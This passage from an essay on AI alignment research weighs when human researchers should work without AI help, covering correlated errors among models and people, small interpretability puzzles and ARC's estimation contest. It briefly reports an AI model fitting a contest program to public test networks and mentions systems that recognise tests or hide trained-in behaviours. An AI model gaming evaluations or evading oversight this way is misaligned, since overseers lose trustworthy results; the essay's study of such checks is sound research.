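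Software engineers tested a similar hope in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. If the teams make their mistakes independently, the majority should rarely be wrong.

To test this, Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that used simulated radar readings to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted each program only after it had passed 200 tests. Then they ran all 27 programs on a million more.

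Of the 27 programs, six never failed and another 17 got more than 99.9 per cent of the tests right. But there were 1,255 tests on which at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126, a figure calculated from the statistic that Knight and Leveson report. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Using students from two universities didn't help much, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both. Most of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several mistakes that others also made.

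Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. That would be worrying for alignment research, because reviewers might likewise catch the unusual mistakes in both human and AI studies and miss the ones that seem natural to everybody.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that separately written programs might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and they didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs. Still, the experiment makes it hard to assume that people make independent mistakes just because they work apart.

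In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

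The agents' mistakes were far less varied than the students'. Of the 48 AI-written programs, 21 failed at least once, which makes 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same tests. No two of the students' failing programs did that, since no two had the same number of failures. The number of tests on which programs overlapped exceeded chance by more for the students (about tenfold) than for the agents (less than fourfold), but this measure ignores how many programs failed on each test.

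Many of the agents made the same geometric error. They had to work out whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Instead, they found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. The error appeared in programs from different companies' models and in all three languages.

Combining the programs still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Part of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed over 10,000 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting couldn't remove the common error when at least two of the three programs had it, and the worst groups of three failed 419 times.

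The same pattern appears across a wider range of programming problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30 per cent. The researchers also read the faulty code and found that programs which failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault, so comparing only the results would have underestimated how much the programs had in common.

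### How often language models are wrong together

Programming is very different from judging whether a model is safe, but studies of other tasks also find that models tend to share errors. The largest is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). In one of its datasets, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly more options per question, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

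More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Waiting for better models may therefore not solve the problem, since they would make fewer mistakes but might share more of the ones they did make.

Shared errors are also a problem when AI is used to review AI research. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that each judge overrated the models that were less accurate than itself. When a model gave a wrong answer that the judge would also have given, the judge marked it as right. An AI reviewing an alignment study could likewise approve a bad assumption that it would have made itself.

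Asking many models doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but the vote often went against it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

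Some pairs of models share far more errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to difficult science questions when at least one of them was wrong. Across four example pairs, the rate ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 per cent. So a carefully chosen model from another developer might provide some of the independence that a laboratory wants from people.

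None of these results shows that people would do better. A multiple-choice question may have a wrong answer that looks right to almost anyone, and then people would choose it too. Evidence for reserving problems has to compare people's errors with models' errors.

### Whether people make different mistakes

The best comparison comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 2,133 written patient cases that physicians had already diagnosed, and let each model list up to five possible diagnoses. Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, but adding even one physician to a model, or to a group of models, made the combined diagnosis more accurate.

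It helped because physicians and models often failed on different cases. Depending on the model, physicians named the correct diagnosis in 30 to 38 per cent of the cases that the model missed. If the errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been higher, at about 51 per cent, which was the average physician's accuracy across all cases.

This gives a very rough estimate of the missing number in the worked example. The physicians missed 49 per cent of diagnoses overall, but between 62 and 70 per cent in the cases that the models missed. A difference of about that size would arise if the physicians shared the models' blind spots in between a quarter and two fifths of those cases. If unaided alignment researchers shared a flaw with the AI studies equally often, a pass from them would reduce the chance of danger from 2.4 per cent to roughly 1.4–1.6 per cent.

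There are good reasons not to take that range too seriously. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and physicians might have less to add to a current one. Diagnoses also have known answers, so physicians have spent their careers finding out when they were wrong. Alignment researchers mostly haven't had that feedback, at least on the fuzzy questions that matter most for safety.

*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) also compares people and models directly, using a statistic that is 0 when two respondents' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are as closely linked as possible. Errors were linked even among people, with an average of 0.39, but much more closely among language models, with an average of 0.86. Groups that mixed the two averaged 0.55.

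Forecasting gives a less encouraging result. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro says that 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster errs in the same direction.

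Spiro's more relevant finding is that, on questions settled before ChatGPT existed, people had tended to be wrong in the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. The correlation covers only five subject areas, so it is weak evidence. But if Spiro is right, the models' errors come partly from human ones, and someone working unaided could make the same mistake as an agent without ever having used one.

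In alignment, AI agents and human researchers seem quite likely to share the same mistakes. Language models learn from the papers and online discussions that alignment researchers write and read. If the field has a mistaken idea of what a deceptive model would look like inside, both the agents and the people probably have it. People who repeated the agents' experiment by hand would then catch coding errors and strange set-up choices, but probably not the mistaken idea.

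AI can also influence people's ideas. Heidari and Mohseni cite research in which AI assistance made people's ideas more similar, and a study that linked AI use to a narrower range of topics across science. They add that this evidence is about current tools, and that better systems might deliberately vary their assumptions and methods. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's answers do. If researchers get most of their ideas from a few similar models, their ideas will probably become more similar too.

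It is less clear how far this carries over to work that people do without AI. Spiro tested this with 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. People's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but the shift was no longer statistically significant once Spiro accounted for both sets of forecasts moving towards the truth. The study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Skilled forecasters may also be unusually resistant to such a shift.

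A researcher who uses AI agents four days a week will probably bring some habits from that work to a reserved problem on the fifth. The reserved work may therefore not be fully independent even if everyone follows the rules, and it may become less so as people spend more of their working lives with AI. Seeing the AI's answer first would reduce independence further, because people tend to anchor on answers they have already seen.

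Nobody has measured how much the errors of human and AI alignment researchers overlap, and for the failures that matter most, it may be impossible. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently when the programs must almost never fail, because there would be too few failures to count. Alignment has a similar problem, since a laboratory can't collect a large sample of dangerous models that its researchers wrongly declared safe. It could plant errors in harmless studies and see who finds them, but planted errors might be easier to find than real ones.

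Still, the direct comparisons all suggest that people share many errors with each other and with models, but fewer than models share among themselves. This supports treating unaided work as partly independent, and using a figure closer to 1.7 per cent than 1.0 per cent in an example like the one above.

### What makes a problem useful as evidence

If the aim is to gain evidence, the most important requirement is that nobody already knows the answer to the problem. A person who finds a flaw that a colleague planted has shown that they are good at finding flaws, but the laboratory has learned nothing new about its next model.

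The answer also has to bear on a decision about safety. The unaided study in the worked example was useful because a failing result could have made the laboratory stop. If the laboratory would release the model whatever the researchers found, it has no reason to reserve the problem on these grounds. The strongest candidates are claims that many parts of a safety assessment rely on, such as "the model can't tell our tests from real use", because a mistake in one could invalidate the rest of the assessment.

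The answer should also be hard to check. When an agent writes a mathematical proof, people can often verify it with a program, and then it doesn't matter much who wrote the proof. Unaided work adds most when a judgement can only be checked by comparing it with another judgement, so the best problems for evidence tend to be fuzzy ones, where it is also hardest to tell whether the unaided answer is right.

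The human researchers should be free to use a different method from the agents. If the AI studies all used one kind of lie detector, people could build the same detector by hand, but they would learn more about any flaw those studies might share by testing the model's honesty another way. If agents also chose which situations to test, the researchers should probably draw up their own list, since the agents' choice could carry over a mistake.

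Most of this conflicts with what people need for practice:

| | To build skill | To gain evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Somebody already knows it | Nobody knows it |
| Feedback | Soon and clear | Often late, and perhaps never |
| Consequences | Small, so that people can afford to be wrong | Large enough to affect a safety decision |
| Difficulty | Easy at first, then harder | Whatever the decision requires |
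| People | Those with the most to learn | The most capable available |
| Method | A standard one that people need to learn | Preferably one that the agents didn't use |

Suppose a laboratory has six weeks to decide whether it can rely on its lie detector. Giving the question to two newcomers would be good practice for them, but their answer would be weak evidence. In the worked example, an unaided study can be weaker than the AI studies and still help, but one that passed unsafe models as often as safe ones would add nothing, however independent it was. The two best researchers would produce better evidence, but they probably need the practice least, and they might not find out for years whether they were right.

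The conflict is smaller when nobody knows the answer yet but it will soon be known. For example, researchers could predict how a new model will behave on a difficult test that the laboratory plans to run next month. Their prediction would give the laboratory an independent view in the meantime, and they could later check their judgement against the result. This doesn't work for the most important questions, such as whether a model would behave well with far more power than it has now, because nobody can safely run that test.

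Before choosing who will work on a reserved problem, a laboratory should usually decide whether the problem is meant to train newcomers or to provide evidence that does not depend on AI. If it tries to do both at once, it could easily teach the newcomers little and produce an answer that nobody would act on.

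## Small interpretability puzzles and toy theory questions

Small problems are probably the easiest to reserve. An interpretability puzzle involves working out how a tiny neural network does its task, while a toy theory question requires a calculation or proof about a simplified version of an AI system. A network with ten weights is small enough for one person to know all of it without relying on an agent's summary. The work needs little computing, and people can often check an answer by running the network or redoing the algebra.

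This makes unaided work practical, though not necessarily worthwhile. AI agents also tend to do well on small problems with checkable answers, and a result about a ten-weight network may not help a laboratory decide whether to release a large one.

### Explaining a ten-weight network

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that serve as test cases for interpretability. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They worked hard on one with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it. They argue that the field has spent too little time on complete explanations of slightly complex networks, compared with partial explanations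 of enormous ones. Before anyone can completely explain a model with billions of parameters, it should probably be easy to explain one with a few hundred.

ARC has spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, a task it calls "2nd argmax". For the sequence 3, 9, 5, the right answer is the third position, because 5 is the second-largest number. The network takes in one number at a time and keeps a few running values, called hidden neurons. At each step it combines the old values with the new number and replaces any negative result with zero. After the last number it computes a score for each position, and the highest score is its answer. In symbols:

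$$h_{t+1}=\max\left(0,\;W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\right),\qquad \text{scores}=W^{oh}h_n$$

Here $x_t$ is the number at step $t$, counting from zero, and $n$ is the length of the sequence. The vector $h_t$ holds the values of the hidden neurons, which start at zero. The three $W$s are tables of weights.

The smallest network that ARC analyses has two hidden neurons and takes two numbers, so it has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weights. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a version that is always right, in which every weight is either 1 or −1. If $p$ and $q$ are its two hidden neurons and $x$ is the next number, each step replaces them with:

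$$p_{\text{new}}=\max(0,\,-p+q+x),\qquad q_{\text{new}}=\max(0,\,p-q-x)$$

After the last number, the first position scores $p-q$ and the second scores $q-p$.

Suppose the numbers are 3 and then 5. After the first number, the hidden neurons are 3 and 0, because the second would be −3 and negative values become zero. After the second number, the first neuron is −3 + 0 + 5 = 2, and the second is 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which becomes zero. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network chooses the first position, where the 3 is. For any two numbers, the first score is $x_1-x_0$ and the second is $x_0-x_1$, so the smaller number gets the higher score.

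The trained network is slightly worse. ARC rescales the network's neurons, which doesn't change its answers. The weights then have the same pattern of plus and minus signs, but many are not exactly 1 or −1. ARC proves that the second score minus the first always has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in.

In four of the regions, only one hidden neuron is active at the end, and the answer is right regardless of the exact sizes of the weights. The other two regions surround the line where the two numbers are equal. Both neurons are active there, and the network is always right only if their contributions balance so that $a_0=a_1$. Training made $a_0$ and $a_1$ equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 ($2^{11}$).

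The small imbalance leaves a thin wedge of pairs that the network gets wrong. ARC draws both numbers from a standard normal distribution, so every direction from the origin is equally likely and the error rate is the wedge's share of a full circle. This is about 1 in $2\pi\times 2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

### Judging an explanation by its estimate

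An explanation of how a network works can easily be convincing but wrong. ARC guards against this by requiring an explanation to produce a number. In ARC's view, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its performance by reasoning from its weights. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. The alternative is sampling, where researchers run the network on many random inputs and count its mistakes.

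Some mechanistic estimates are very crude. If a network chooses between ten positions, someone could guess that its accuracy is 10 per cent without looking at its weights. ARC therefore has two ways of judging how good an estimate is.

The simpler one compares its error with that of sampling for the same amount of computing. The ten-weight analysis took a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate an error rate of 1 in 13,000. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network.

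ARC calls the stricter test surprise accounting. It counts how many surprising facts an explanation relies on, and adds whatever surprise about the network's accuracy is left over. The unit is the bit, roughly the answer to one yes-or-no question that could have gone either way. For the ten-weight network, ARC counts:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights and whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is bigger than 1 in size
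- 4 bits for checking whether $a_0$ or $a_1$ is larger in each of the four easy regions
- about 22 bits for finding that $a_0$ and $a_1$ are almost equal in the other two, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits, with almost nothing left over. ARC considers its understanding complete if the total is no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

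This rules out explaining a larger network by listing everything it does. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them one by one would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
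| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Full, more or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons | Partial |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. That approach isn't enough for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function.

They found two neurons that together track the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative). One holds the maximum before the latest number, and the other holds how far the latest number exceeded it. After 2 and then 7, they would hold roughly 2 and 5. Three more neurons help compute what the maximum would be if one of the recent numbers were missing. This is useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

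That accounts for five of the 16 hidden neurons. Most of the others have denser connections, and ARC could not turn what it knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC says doing as well as sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

At least two readers have since worked on it and posted their progress online. One found that four of the neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The other found that the network makes no mistakes if every number except the largest two is set to zero, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its errors. An ARC researcher asked the second reader whether they could turn their argument into an estimate of accuracy by deducing patterns from the weights instead of observing them, and thought the reader was getting close. Neither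 reader said whether they had used AI, so we can't tell from their progress how far a person can get without it.

### Puzzles made for training

Alejandro Acelas designed three puzzles to teach people interpretability. He modelled them on capture-the-flag contests in computer security, where players break into a practice system to recover a piece of text called the flag. Those contests have a clear goal, so everyone can tell whether a player has succeeded, and Acelas thinks interpretability training often lacks such a goal. A website automatically scores each solution to his puzzles against answers the player can't see.

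All three use small transformers, the type of network behind language models:

- **Repairing a network.** The network should recognise palindromes, but one of its parts has all its weights set to zero. Players have to work out what the missing part should do and set its weights by hand.
- **Predicting unfamiliar behaviour.** The network adds short binary numbers. Players have to work out what it does with longer inputs, where it performs a different but related task, without running it on any.
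- **Finding hidden behaviours.** The network follows one rule on more than 99.999 per cent of possible inputs. Acelas also trained it to behave differently on inputs that match one of five secret patterns, such as every number being a multiple of three, and players have to find the patterns.

Each puzzle also restricts the methods players may use. In the palindrome puzzle, they can't use an optimisation algorithm to find the missing weights, and in the last one, they can't run the network on huge batches of inputs and sort the odd results. Without these rules, people could get the answer and learn very little about the network. None of the rules mentions AI help, but a laboratory could easily add a rule restricting it for the same reason.

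Acelas expected the palindrome puzzle to take someone with some background about a weekend. He had made only preliminary attempts at the other two and thought they might be impossible with current tools, so a laboratory should try any puzzle before giving it to a newcomer.

### How well agents explain small networks

AI agents can already do a lot of this. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested four AI models on 84 small transformers, built so that the researchers knew what every important part did. They told the agents which parts mattered, usually one or two, and asked what each part did and what the whole network was for.

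The best model on each measure put 79 per cent of the parts in the right category and identified 83 per cent of the tasks. The models did worse at describing the parts in writing, with a top average score of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is completely correct. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing them, because their plans were incomplete, their code crashed, or they never reached a conclusion.

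The models in that study, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, already have successors that may well do better. The agents' task was also easier than ARC's, since they didn't have to estimate a network's accuracy from their explanations.

Agents' success on well-known puzzles can be misleading. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six tasks that human researchers had analysed in published papers. Its explanations looked competitive with the experts', but the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published results and could guess others from superficial clues.

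Some of the experts' explanations also looked doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one part of a network as attending to the previous word or word fragment. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary pieces of text and found that it attended most to the previous word or fragment in only 42 per cent of cases.

In a reserve, a newcomer who repeats a published analysis might find the answer online by accident, or be marked wrong for noticing something the experts missed. A colleague can avoid both problems by taking a little time to train a new network with a known secret, as Acelas did with his hidden patterns.

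### What the puzzles are good for

Small interpretability puzzles are good practice. They give quick, clear feedback, mistakes are harmless, and a laboratory can start people on models with ten parameters and move up to larger ones. They also teach people to design tests that could prove a hypothesis false, the skill Khan and colleagues found weakest in agents. People need that skill to review an agent's explanation of a large model.

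Requiring a numerical estimate, as ARC does, would make the practice even better. A newcomer who has found the neurons that track a maximum may feel they understand the network. If they then have to predict its accuracy, they find out how much they haven't explained.

It is uncertain whether skill at small puzzles transfers to larger models. People can check every case in a ten-weight network, but in a large model they have to choose a few cases to look at. Someone could become excellent at checking every case and remain poor at choosing which ones to check, so a course of puzzles should probably include some networks too big to check completely.

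The puzzles are much weaker as evidence. No laboratory will delay a model because of what someone learned about a 32-parameter network. It also matters little who estimated such a network's accuracy, because anyone can check the estimate by running the network.

Unaided explanations could still be useful for testing AI interpretability tools. A laboratory that wants to use an agent's explanations in a safety assessment could first ask the agent to explain a small network that two researchers have already worked out by hand, without publishing their answer. If the agent confidently gives a different explanation, the laboratory has some reason to doubt the tool. Khan and colleagues get a similar check without unaided work by designing networks with known parts, which is easier and more certain. Hand-made answers would be worth the effort mainly for networks like those in AlgZoo, where training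 produced a mechanism that nobody designed.

### Predicting a random network's average output

ARC is mainly interested in theory that would work on networks of any size. In 2026 it turned one of its theoretical questions, how to predict a network's average output from its weights without running it on many examples, into a contest.

With a single neuron, this takes a few lines. Suppose a neuron receives two independent inputs, $x$ and $y$, each from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). It computes $z=3x+4y$ and outputs $z$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. The variances add up to $3^2+4^2=25$, so $z$ is normal with a standard deviation of 5. Negative values contribute nothing, and the average output is:

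$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,z)]=\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{1}{5\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/50}\,dz=\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 2.0$$

Sampling would be a slow way to get this number. Individual outputs have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so bringing the typical error down to 0.01 would take around 85,000 runs.

The difficulty starts with the next layer. We can add a second neuron alongside the first, and a third in the next layer that outputs $\max(0,\text{first}-\text{second})$. If the second neuron also computes $3x+4y$, it always equals the first, and the third always outputs zero. If the second computes $4x-3y$ instead, its average output is still 2.0, but it is independent of the first, and the third neuron averages about 1.4. So to predict the next layer, we need to know how neurons vary together as well as their averages, and a layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs. Even knowing how each pair varies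 together isn't enough, because outputs that have had their negative values cut off are no longer normally distributed.

The usual shortcut is to pretend that each layer's inputs are normally distributed and apply the one-neuron formula layer by layer. Each layer adds a small error, and the errors build up with depth.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts contests, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in its last layer. No exact formula exists, so AIcrowd compares the estimates with averages from running the network a huge number of times. Each program has a computing budget, which in the first main phase would have covered roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of that phase's networks, each with 32 layers of 256 neurons.

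ARC cares about this because it would like to know whether a very capable AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many inputs may not reveal this, because the system might recognise the test, but reasoning from its weights might reveal it. Such methods are hard to develop even for tiny trained networks, so ARC is starting with random networks and hopes to adapt the methods to each step of training later.

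The contest encourages entrants to use AI. After the warm-up round, ARC said that many of the best submissions appeared to have been produced with help from language models, though it didn't know how much. A security engineer who entered the contest and wrote about it as jamesrahenry reported that nearly every late write-up in the first main phase disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments while a person directed and audited them. One entrant produced an 82-page report without opening a code editor during the competition.

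That sample is selective, because only about 20 participants published their findings and the leaderboard had 311 entrants. Still, it is hard to see how someone working by hand could have competed. In the forum discussion below *A technique census of Phase 1*, an AI-assisted digest of the published methods, another entrant said that their AI tools had done most of the work and that they themselves had been "kind of worthless".

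The agents also needed supervision. When one entrant's score improved suddenly, they asked a different model to check why, and it found that the first model had fitted the program to the public test networks instead of finding a better method. Separately, two entries at the top of the public leaderboard for much of the phase were far more accurate than any published method could explain, and they disappeared after a final rescoring.

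ARC wants good scores, but it also offers a separate prize for the method that most improves its understanding. It says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) that it is less interested in opaque code that AI has optimised. Entrants have to disclose how they used AI, and if they pass on an AI system's explanation without checking it, they should label it as guesswork. The Leiden Declaration's proposal for human descriptions of automated proofs has a similar purpose.

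In the first main phase, variations on sampling tended to do best, so the organisers changed the shape of the networks to help methods based on analysing the weights. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) gives the new size as 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and the entry deadline as 17 October.

### What a person with a pencil could add

The contest would be a poor problem to reserve, because much of the effort went into saving computation under its accounting rules, and people learn little about alignment from that. But the entrants' write-ups contain smaller questions that would suit one person very well.

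One of them concerns skew, where one tail of a distribution is longer than the other. The usual shortcut ignores skew, and a standard correction includes a term for it. Several entrants reported that the correction made their estimates worse. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, several of those results came from a sign error in the usual derivation, which led entrants to add the term instead of subtracting it. With the right sign and accurate measurements of the skew, the estimation error fell roughly tenfold.

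Someone could have caught this mistake without algebra. Suppose a neuron's input has a positive average and a long right tail. Less of its distribution lies far below zero than in a normal distribution with the same average and spread. Cutting off the negative part therefore raises the average by less, so the correction has to be negative. Thinking of checks like this takes practice, and they apply far beyond random networks. The example also shows that several studies can repeat one error when they rely on the same derivation, although here another participant found it, quite possibly with AI help.

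A still more self-contained question is why multiplying the shortcut's answer by about 0.992 cut its squared error by a factor of three. Two teams found almost the same number by trial, 0.9921 and 0.99278, but nobody had been able to derive it when jamesrahenry wrote about it in August. This would be a nice reserved problem for someone who likes probability, because they would know roughly what number to expect and could test each step by simulation. An agent may well derive it first, but that wouldn't spoil the exercise if the person didn't look at the solution.

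Toy theory questions are good practice for people who will need to follow mathematical arguments about AI systems. Learners can start with one neuron, add a second, and then add a second layer, checking their answers against a simulation at each stage. These questions are less useful for someone who will mostly judge experiments on large models, because they involve no messy data and no doubt about what to measure.

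The answers are weak evidence for the same reason the puzzle solutions are. If an agent predicts that a neuron's average output is 2.0, anyone can check by running the network, so a second prediction from a person adds almost nothing.

### Theorems that a computer can check

Running a network can't prove a general theorem, but a proof checker can verify a proof of one. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules. It doesn't have a language model's biases, so a passed check is a better guarantee than a review by another AI model or, for a long proof, by a tired human referee. Proving the theorem again by hand after it has passed adds very little.

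This matters more as AI gets better at mathematics. One entrant in ARC's contest linked to a ScienceDaily headline crediting Claude Fable 5 with resolving an 87-year-old conjecture. If agents can produce theorems faster than people can read them, machine-checking the proofs is the only realistic way to keep up, and reserving the proofs for people would waste their time.

A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem answers the question somebody cared about. In the contest, for example, many entrants estimated the average output by running the network on a carefully spaced set of 66,048 inputs. One of them proved that no fixed set of that size, within a broad class of methods, could do better by more than about 0.023 per cent, and certified the key calculation by computer. But the theorem concerns an idealised average over infinitely wide networks and covers only part of the program the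 entrant submitted. The census quotes the entrant's caveat that the theorem "does not explain the leaderboard score".

The gap can be more dangerous when the subject is safety. Someone could prove that the ten-weight network is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time on random inputs, and a proof checker would accept the proof. But the network's mistakes lie in a thin wedge of inputs, and anyone who knows where that wedge is can make the network fail every time. The theorem is true but almost irrelevant to whether the network ever fails, or whether an opponent could make it fail. ARC's question about unusual situations is much closer to those questions than to the one about average performance.

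ARC's conjecture about matching sampling has a similar trap. The conjecture allows the mechanistic method some "suitable advice" about each network. If a formal version let the advice be anything, the advice could contain the right answer, and the conjecture would be trivial to prove. A useful version has to limit the advice, and choosing the limit requires understanding what the conjecture is for.

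Unaided work is more valuable here, because competent people can disagree about whether a formal statement captures an informal worry, and no program can settle the question. Before seeing an agent's theorem, two researchers could each write down what a theorem on the subject would have to establish to be reassuring. They could then compare their versions with the agent's and look for assumptions that appear in only one. This might take a few days, while proving the theorem by hand could take months. The researchers might still share the agent's blind spots, for example if everyone in the field habitually thinks about average performance.

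ARC's whole programme rests on a larger judgement that methods for random networks will lead to methods for trained ones. When a reader asked what this was based on, ARC cited examples where its conjecture seems to hold, a lack of convincing counterexamples, and more abstract reasoning, and described the choice of research direction as a judgement call. Independent human opinions on this question would be useful, and no contest score can settle it. But it is no longer a toy question, and experienced researchers who have worked on the small cases themselves are best placed to answer it.

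## Replicating published alignment results by hand

Small puzzles are good practice but provide weak evidence. Repeating published experiments on larger models comes closer to providing both practice and evidence, because the people who repeat them can compare their answers with the published ones, and a laboratory may be relying on the results. How much they and others learn depends on how much of the original experiment they keep.

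### Rerunning, rebuilding and redesigning

Suppose a paper reports that a lie detector trained on one set of questions catches 90 per cent of a model's lies on another set. The quickest way to check this is to download the researchers' code and rerun it. That can expose a miscopied number, a step missing from the released code, or a result that depends on lucky random choices. But a rerun repeats every mistake in the code. If some questions appear in both sets, the detector may have memorised them, and the rerun will give 90 per cent again. Rerunning the code also takes little skill beyond installing software, unless the person reads the code closely.

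Rebuilding means writing new code from the description in the paper. Two people who compile their own question sets would probably not repeat the accidental overlap, and their detector might catch only 70 per cent of lies. They would also discover choices the paper never mentions, such as which layer of the network the detector reads. This is very good practice in coding and debugging, because they must fix their own errors, as the unaided programmers in the Trio trial did. But a rebuild keeps the original experiment's design. If all the lies in the paper are about geography and all the true statements are about history, the original and rebuilt detectors may both have learned to spot geography.

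To catch that, someone has to test the same claim with a new design. They might give the model a reason to lie, such as a role as a dishonest salesman, and see whether the detector flags the lies. This takes more judgement than rebuilding the original experiment, because they have to decide for themselves what a fair test would be. Even a new design shares the claim's own assumptions, such as that a lie looks much the same inside a model whatever the motive.

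A replication that differs more from the original gives stronger evidence if it succeeds, but its failure is harder to interpret. If the original code doesn't produce the published number, something is wrong with the code or the paper. If the salesman test fails, the paper may be wrong, the claim may hold only for simple factual lies, or the test may be bad.

Failed replications are ambiguous too. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an AI agent called Faraday that replicated claims from multiple papers. It failed in several cases where its developers were confident that the original work was rigorous and honestly reported, so they don't treat its failures as evidence against those papers.

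A successful rebuild can also mislead. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), which is not about alignment, researchers rebuilt a system called LeWorldModel and found a large effect in their trained copy. They had committed to the test in advance, run enough trials and controlled for other explanations. The effect still disappeared when they ran the same copy differently, and again when they switched to another copy. They concluded that a rebuild establishes a result only for the copy tested. Anyone rebuilding an alignment experiment should therefore train several copies if they can.

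*Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* is a plan to repeat safety experiments whenever a new model comes out. It distinguishes running the released code from replicating a paper from scratch. For one paper with high-quality code and results that others had already replicated, the team would only adapt the code. They plan to start with a pilot using one part-time undergraduate and expect few experiments to cost more than $5,000. If the pilot works, that will be some evidence that newcomers can do useful replications.

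### A result that others rebuilt

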